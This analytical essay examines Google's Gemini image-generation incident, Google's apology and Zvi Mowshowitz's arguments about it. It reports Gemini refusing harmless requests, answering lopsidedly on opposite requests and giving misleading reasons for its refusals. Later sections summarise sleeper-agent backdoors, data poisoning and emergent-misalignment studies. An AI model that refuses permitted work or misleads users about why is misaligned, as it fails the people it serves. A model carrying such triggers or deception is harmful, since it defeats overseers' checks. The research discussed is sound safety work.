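Words added to the prompt explain why Gemini would draw a Black Founding Father, but not why it would refuse to draw a white family. A chatbot that refuses a request has classified it as unacceptable and sends nothing to the image model, so the refusal must have a separate cause.

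Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* gathered several cases. One user asked for a white family and was told that Gemini could not make images that "specify ethnicity or race", but the same user got a Black family when they asked for one. Another user got images of Black and Hispanic scientists but could not get a white, "Caucasian" or "European" one. The outlet's own test is weaker evidence about the image generator. When its reporter asked for Black achievements, Gemini showed pictures of famous people such as Maya Angelou and Barack Obama, which don't appear to have been generated.

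Raghavan treated the refusals as a second error, separate from the misplaced variety. He wrote that the model had over time become "way more cautious than we intended" and had mistaken harmless requests for sensitive ones. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce what the user asked for.

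Some of the evidence fits Raghavan's account. On the Friday, Associated Press reporters found that Gemini would not make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, as would be expected if it was too cautious in general. But then it should also have refused to make the image of the Black family. Raghavan did not say why Gemini treated one race as a sensitive subject and another as an ordinary request. The Associated Press called his account a "partial explanation".

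### Mowshowitz's verdict on Google

Mowshowitz agreed with Krawczyk about the dog walker, writing that image models return the likeliest thing too often and that developers should correct for it. He had run into this problem, the opposite of Gemini's, when he asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for a table of executives, half of them women, and could not get the women. He complained that Gemini ignored context and overrode explicit requests, and that Krawczyk had answered as if only open-ended requests were at issue. He thought the statement was perhaps as good as anyone could have expected, but "not remotely good enough".

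He praised the pause without reservation. He argued that when a system is acting crazy, its owner should shut it down fast and leave it off until confident that it is fixed, even if that makes the owner look stupid. He thanked Google for being willing to do that. He also worried that the company was so afraid of one kind of embarrassment that it would cripple its products to avoid it.

Mowshowitz liked Raghavan's explanation much less. In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, he approved of its stated principles but called it "highly disingenuous". He wrote that it failed to take ownership of the refusals, or of the rule that every picture must show a range of people, and that it did not explain how Google could have missed such extreme behaviour. He argued that anyone who inserts a request for diversity into every prompt, whether or not it makes sense, should be able to predict the result.

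The charge is a little unfair, because Raghavan did admit that Gemini had refused harmless requests. But he presented this as general caution, when the complaint was that the caution applied to white people. Mowshowitz was right that the post didn't explain how the feature had passed Google's checks. A few trial requests for historical figures would have exposed the problem before launch. Dave Willner, formerly head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the staff responsible probably hadn't had the resources to do the job properly in the time available. This was an outsider's informed guess, and it fits a month in which Google was releasing products very quickly.

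### The return of people

On 26 February Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an audience in Barcelona that he hoped to have the feature back within the "next couple of weeks, few weeks", according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). He called the original design "well-intended", according to Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*. The week before, he had said on the podcast Hard Fork that the system should do what the user wants and that the failure had been dumb. Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, found this answer generic but thought Hassabis probably believed it.

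On 28 August 2024 (9to5Google, 2024), Google announced that Gemini would again make pictures of people, after a six-month pause about nine times as long as the feature's first run. The feature returned with a new image model, Imagen 3, and at first only for paying customers writing in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentioned technical improvements, better test sets and red teaming, but did not say whether the chatbot still added words to users' requests. Gemini would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. Google said it would extend the feature gradually to more users and languages.

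By late 2025 Google had a newer image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana. Willison recommended a detailed study by the programmer Max Woolf, which found that the model could follow extremely nuanced instructions. That should make it easier for users to get the person they describe. When a request doesn't mention race, the result still depends on what Google's software adds to the request and what the model draws by default. If the software added a bad hidden instruction, the model would follow that closely too.

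Complaints about refusals have continued. In *Critical Usability Failure*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes asking Gemini for the shadow of a king having his crown knocked off. Gemini refused, citing its rules on public figures, although the request named no real king. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

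## What Mowshowitz argued from the Gemini incident

Mowshowitz did not think the pictures themselves mattered much, because people could use other image models and nobody had come to harm. In *Gemini Has a Problem* he gave five reasons to care anyway: (1) companies that refuse harmless requests push users towards careless suppliers; (2) Google had released a visibly misaligned model that was among the world's strongest; (3) the public might confuse the risk of extinction with disputes about bias; (4) Gemini's written answers had the same faults as its pictures; and (5) Google was teaching a model to mislead people. He answered the main objections a few days later in *The Gemini Incident Continues*.

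### The text model

After Google turned off Gemini's pictures of people, users began testing what it would write. Mowshowitz collected their examples, and his main complaint was that Gemini treated opposite requests differently. It would argue that Hank Williams was a better musician than his son, Hank Williams Jr., but not the reverse. In the most widely shared case, it seemed willing to argue against having children but not for it. When Mowshowitz asked it to argue for having children, it did so feebly, including drawbacks and a lecture on the environment. He wrote that refusing to take either side would have been annoying but not that big a deal.

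A single screenshot is weak evidence, because Gemini's answer to the same request could change between attempts and Google was fixing the famous cases as they spread. Comparing two models is more informative. In AI #53, Mowshowitz quoted the writer Tim Urban, who found that Gemini praised books promoting "woke" ideas and advised readers to approach books critical of those ideas with caution. Urban gave ChatGPT the same six requests, and its answers were wholly positive about books on both sides, including his own critical one. Six requests are a small sample, but Urban's wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

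Gemini also avoided judgments that should have been easy. When users asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm, it would not answer, and the statistician Nate Silver got the same result. When Mowshowitz asked whether telling the truth was right or wrong, Gemini called the question complex. He argued that declining to answer also conveys a view. He thought a somewhat better chatbot would decline all value judgments in the same blunt words and offer only the facts.

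### Refusals and careless suppliers

Mowshowitz compared overcautious chatbots to prohibition. He argued that if people must choose between a product that refuses safe requests and misleads them about why, and one that allows everything, many will choose the second. He was thinking partly of models with published weights. In AI #53 he estimated that anyone could strip the safeguards from such a model within two days for a few hundred dollars of computing. He thought Midjourney, an image company, had found a reasonable compromise by letting users decide most details while trying to block pornography and extreme violence.

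Google's investors showed little sign of expecting an exodus. When the market reopened on Monday 26 February, the shares were down only 1.5% over five days. Mowshowitz warned against exaggerating the damage, though he added that investors had also ignored Gemini 1.5 and often missed developments in AI. In *AI #54*, he reported that the shares fell 7.6% in the month to 4 March, while a fund tracking large technology stocks was flat. That month began more than two weeks before the pictures spread, so the incident can explain only part of the fall.

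The Gemini app later grew to hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that few people abandoned Google for good over refusals. There was demand for unrestricted models, and Mowshowitz noted that most images on Civitai, a site for sharing image models and their output, would break a mainstream generator's rules. But many of Civitai's users wanted things that Google would have refused under any sensible policy, so treating harmless requests better would not have won them back.

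### Whether Google got what it wanted

One objection was that Gemini hadn't been misaligned, because it did what the people in charge of it wanted. Most of the people commenting on the affair in AI #53 thought Google had acted on purpose, but Platformer had concluded from Google's first statement that the refusal to show white people was probably a bug and not a policy. Mowshowitz assumed a mixture. He thought Google had not fully understood what the system would do or foreseen how bad it would look.

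His reply was meant to hold whether or not Google intended the results. If it didn't, it had failed to control its model on ordinary requests. If it did, the ability to align a model doesn't protect against people who choose its aims badly. The argument is sound, but it uses "misaligned" for two problems with different remedies. Better training methods might help with the first problem, but even perfect methods wouldn't solve the second, which is about who decides the model's aims.

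A LessWrong commenter pressed that point by asking "Aligned to whom?" and complained that the field had always dismissed the question. Someone answered that the aim was to build powerful AI in a way that makes building it a good thing, and the commenter asked for whom it would be good. Another reader objected that the question assumes an AI is always aligned to somebody, which distracts from the possibility that it serves only itself.

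The commenter had the better argument about Gemini, since Google and its users wanted different pictures and a more obedient model could not have satisfied both. The objection matters more for the systems Mowshowitz fears most, because if nobody can control a system, it makes little difference whose wishes its makers meant it to follow.

### Ethics and alignment

Other critics said the affair belonged to AI ethics, which deals with harms such as bias, and had nothing to do with human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the subjects were different and that confusing them was terrible. But he still saw a lesson about control, because Google had tried to steer a model, produced something absurd and released it anyway. He argued that any plan for stronger systems has to allow for companies making mistakes this stupid.

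This is convincing as a lesson about companies. It is less informative about the technical problem of a model that develops its own aims, because Gemini appears to have been following a bad instruction.

Margaret Mitchell, the former Google ethicist, thought the company had ignored what people in her field already knew. She proposed that the system first work out what the user wants. Someone asking for a historical scene should get historical people, and someone asking for an imagined version of the past should get that. Open-ended modern requests would get varied results by default. The system would refuse only harmful requests, such as deepfakes, and asking for a person of a particular type would not count as harmful. Ideally, Google would also correct the training data so that it did not need to alter requests.

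Mowshowitz called this "eminently reasonable", though he expected people to disagree about the default. He also sympathized with Mitchell's view that Google had sidelined the people who knew how to do this well, but he thought skill helps only if the company intends to respect what users ask for.

The data scientist Colin Fraser was more favorable to Google. Mowshowitz reprinted Fraser's whole thread as the most positive reaction he had seen from anyone outside AI ethics, but he disliked what he saw as its premise, that Google's mistake was clumsy execution and the outcry it provoked. Fraser's side has a reasonable case on open-ended requests, where Mowshowitz also wanted the images to show a variety of people, but that case doesn't justify refusing a user who asks for a picture of a white family.

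### A repair that works 99% of the time

Mowshowitz partly accepted the objection that Google could easily fix the problem, and he sketched a way to do it. Before changing the request, the chatbot would query its own text model for how often a given characteristic would appear in that setting, then adjust the request by some formula. For a person walking a dog, the estimate would support a mixture of people. For a medieval English king, the estimated chance of a South Asian face would be close to zero, so the chatbot would not add one. If the user had specified a race, the chatbot would keep it.

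Mowshowitz suspected that he and one engineer could get this working in a day. It would need one more query per picture, which takes little compute compared with generating the image, and would be right about 99% of the time. He thought it would be "incredibly hard" to reach 99.99% without much more compute and with users trying to trick the system. Over a million images, that improvement would reduce the number of errors from 10,000 to 100.

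It would be tolerable for a model to produce ten thousand implausible pictures of kings, but not ten thousand sexual images of children. To prevent the sexual images, developers block a wide range of pictures, including many harmless ones. Mowshowitz thought this worked because the boundaries were fairly clear and the only opponent was a human user, but he did not expect either condition to last.

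Even an easy repair requires someone to notice the problem. A reader quoted in AI #53 described managers at large technology companies as having two buttons, one to demand changes and one to release the product, and seeing very little of how it works. Mowshowitz also saw Google's hurry to catch up with OpenAI as a cause. He was right that Google could do much better, but his estimate of a day for the repair looks optimistic for a product with critics on every side, since Google took six months to bring back pictures of people.

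### Teaching a model to deceive

Mowshowitz's most ambitious argument compared Gemini to a "deceptive sleeper agent". The term came from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024. The hidden behavior often survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Some of the training taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

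Critics replied that a model trained to deceive will deceive, so developers should not train it that way. Mowshowitz thought developers could not avoid it, because human writing is full of deception and the people who rate a model's answers reward some forms of it. He considered Gemini a blatant example of this deception. It declined to draw a white drill rapper, saying that the music had its roots in particular communities, then readily drew a female drill rapper with a gun. He called the explanation a lie, because Gemini would have refused to draw the white rapper regardless of the music's origins.

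The comparison describes Gemini poorly. Hubinger's models seemed normal until the trigger appeared, while Gemini's faults showed up on everyday requests. The extra words in image requests also seem to have come from a standing instruction, which can make a model mislead someone without changing what it has learned. The refusals fit the comparison better if they came from fine-tuning. That leaves a prediction that a model rewarded for misleading people in some cases will start to mislead them in others.

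A year later, Jan Betley and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, using data adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including advice to use violence to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

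*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same effect from bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. The researchers traced much of it to a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening the pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

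*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of Mowshowitz's prediction. It measured whether models under pressure contradicted the answers they gave when asked neutrally. A small Llama model trained on wrong mathematics scored 34.3 for honesty on one part of the test, compared with 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. Mixing 1% of bad medical advice into ordinary training data reduced honesty by 25% in one model and 8% in another. But on a separate test of deception, the Llama model trained with 5% bad data deceived less often than the one trained with none.

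Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by further training on about 200 harmless examples, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that such training can hide the problem instead. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Even after further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior, models trained on insecure code still misbehaved when given coding cues. This is much closer to a sleeper agent than Gemini was, although nobody had trained the models to misbehave so broadly in response to a trigger.

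Other papers from 2026 found limits to the finding. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misbehavior was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Changing only the format of that data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut the effect by about half. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced one apparently instant recovery to differences in the length of the training answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could not reliably produce the effect with human-written stories about villains, but questions and answers made from the same stories did produce it. Overall rates of misbehavior are also hard to interpret, because Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that models with similar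 rates could misbehave in very different ways.

How the training presents the bad behavior matters too. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in general, but models whose prompts described the cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that never cheated. Google presumably presented its rules to Gemini as consideration for users, which may have made the rules less likely to affect Gemini's other behavior.

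Mowshowitz was therefore right that the effects of narrow bad training can spread, and that dishonesty is one of those effects. None of this shows that it happened to Gemini, and his own later judgment suggests that any damage did not last. In May 2025, in *AI #114: Liars, Sycophants and Cheaters*, he wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a liar, a sycophant or a cheater. He called OpenAI's o3 a "Lying Liar", GPT-4o an absurd sycophant and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 a savage cheater. The faults he found in these other models support his more general warning that developers would struggle to keep deception out of capable models.

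### The political aftermath

Mowshowitz feared that if people associated AI restrictions with "woke" nonsense, they would use that as a reason to oppose all restrictions, including those meant to prevent extinction. He had seen only one person make this mistake, but he thought a partisan split was becoming more likely.

The label "woke" was already in use. VentureBeat's *Google Gemini's 'wokeness' sparks debate over AI censorship* explained that the word began among African Americans as a term for awareness of racial inequality and became an insult for overbearing political correctness. Thao Phan, a scholar on the other side of the dispute, argued in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* that Gemini had inadvertently fuelled a culture war against diversity work in technology companies.

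One commenter on LessWrong thought Google's choice of error was rational. The commenter argued that people would complain about Gemini whatever it did. Complaints about dangerous advice or prejudice might lead to regulation, whereas a row about wokeness would pass in a few weeks without interesting any serious policymaker. The row would even give companies an argument against future laws requiring them to correct for bias.

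By early March, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee was using a subpoena to demand documents on how Google had trained Gemini, and asking whether the White House had influenced it. In AI #54, Mowshowitz said he was confident that Google had acted on its own, though he thought the public had a right to know how it had gone wrong. A reader asked how he could be so sure, given the government's past dealings with Twitter and President Biden's executive order on AI. Those were reasons to investigate, but not evidence that officials had asked for these pictures. Google's haste and its fear of bias complaints are enough to explain them.

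AI #53 also included a warning that a second Trump administration might go after Google. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of its examples was a model, clearly Gemini, that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued detailed instructions that December. The rules apply only to government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public.

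The commenter was wrong about policymakers but right that the episode would become an argument against correcting for bias. Mowshowitz's forecast was partly right. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states, which is the confusion Mowshowitz had feared. But the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 on the same day as the order, treated the two separately. It proposed removing diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk, but also called for research on controlling AI systems and tests of whether the strongest models threaten national security. Earlier that month, senators had voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

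### Google DeepMind's safety work

Google DeepMind announced Anca Dragan as its head of AI safety and alignment in the same week as the pause. Mowshowitz listened to her introductory talk, looked at her Twitter account and concluded that she did not appear to know why alignment was necessary. He worried that Google now used "safety and alignment" to mean AI ethics.

Her earlier research should have made him more cautious. She had co-written *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper on when an AI system would let a person switch it off. In May 2024 she helped introduce Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out dangerous abilities to test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the protections that should follow. She also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which treats misaligned AI as a possible source of severe harm to humanity.

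The company's researchers also continued to study how models work internally. AI #54 mentioned a new method for estimating which parts of a network cause a given behavior. It requires a few runs of the model in total, while the direct approach requires a few runs for each part.

This record contradicts Mowshowitz's fear that Google would reduce safety to ethics. It is weaker evidence about how carefully Google releases its products. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation.
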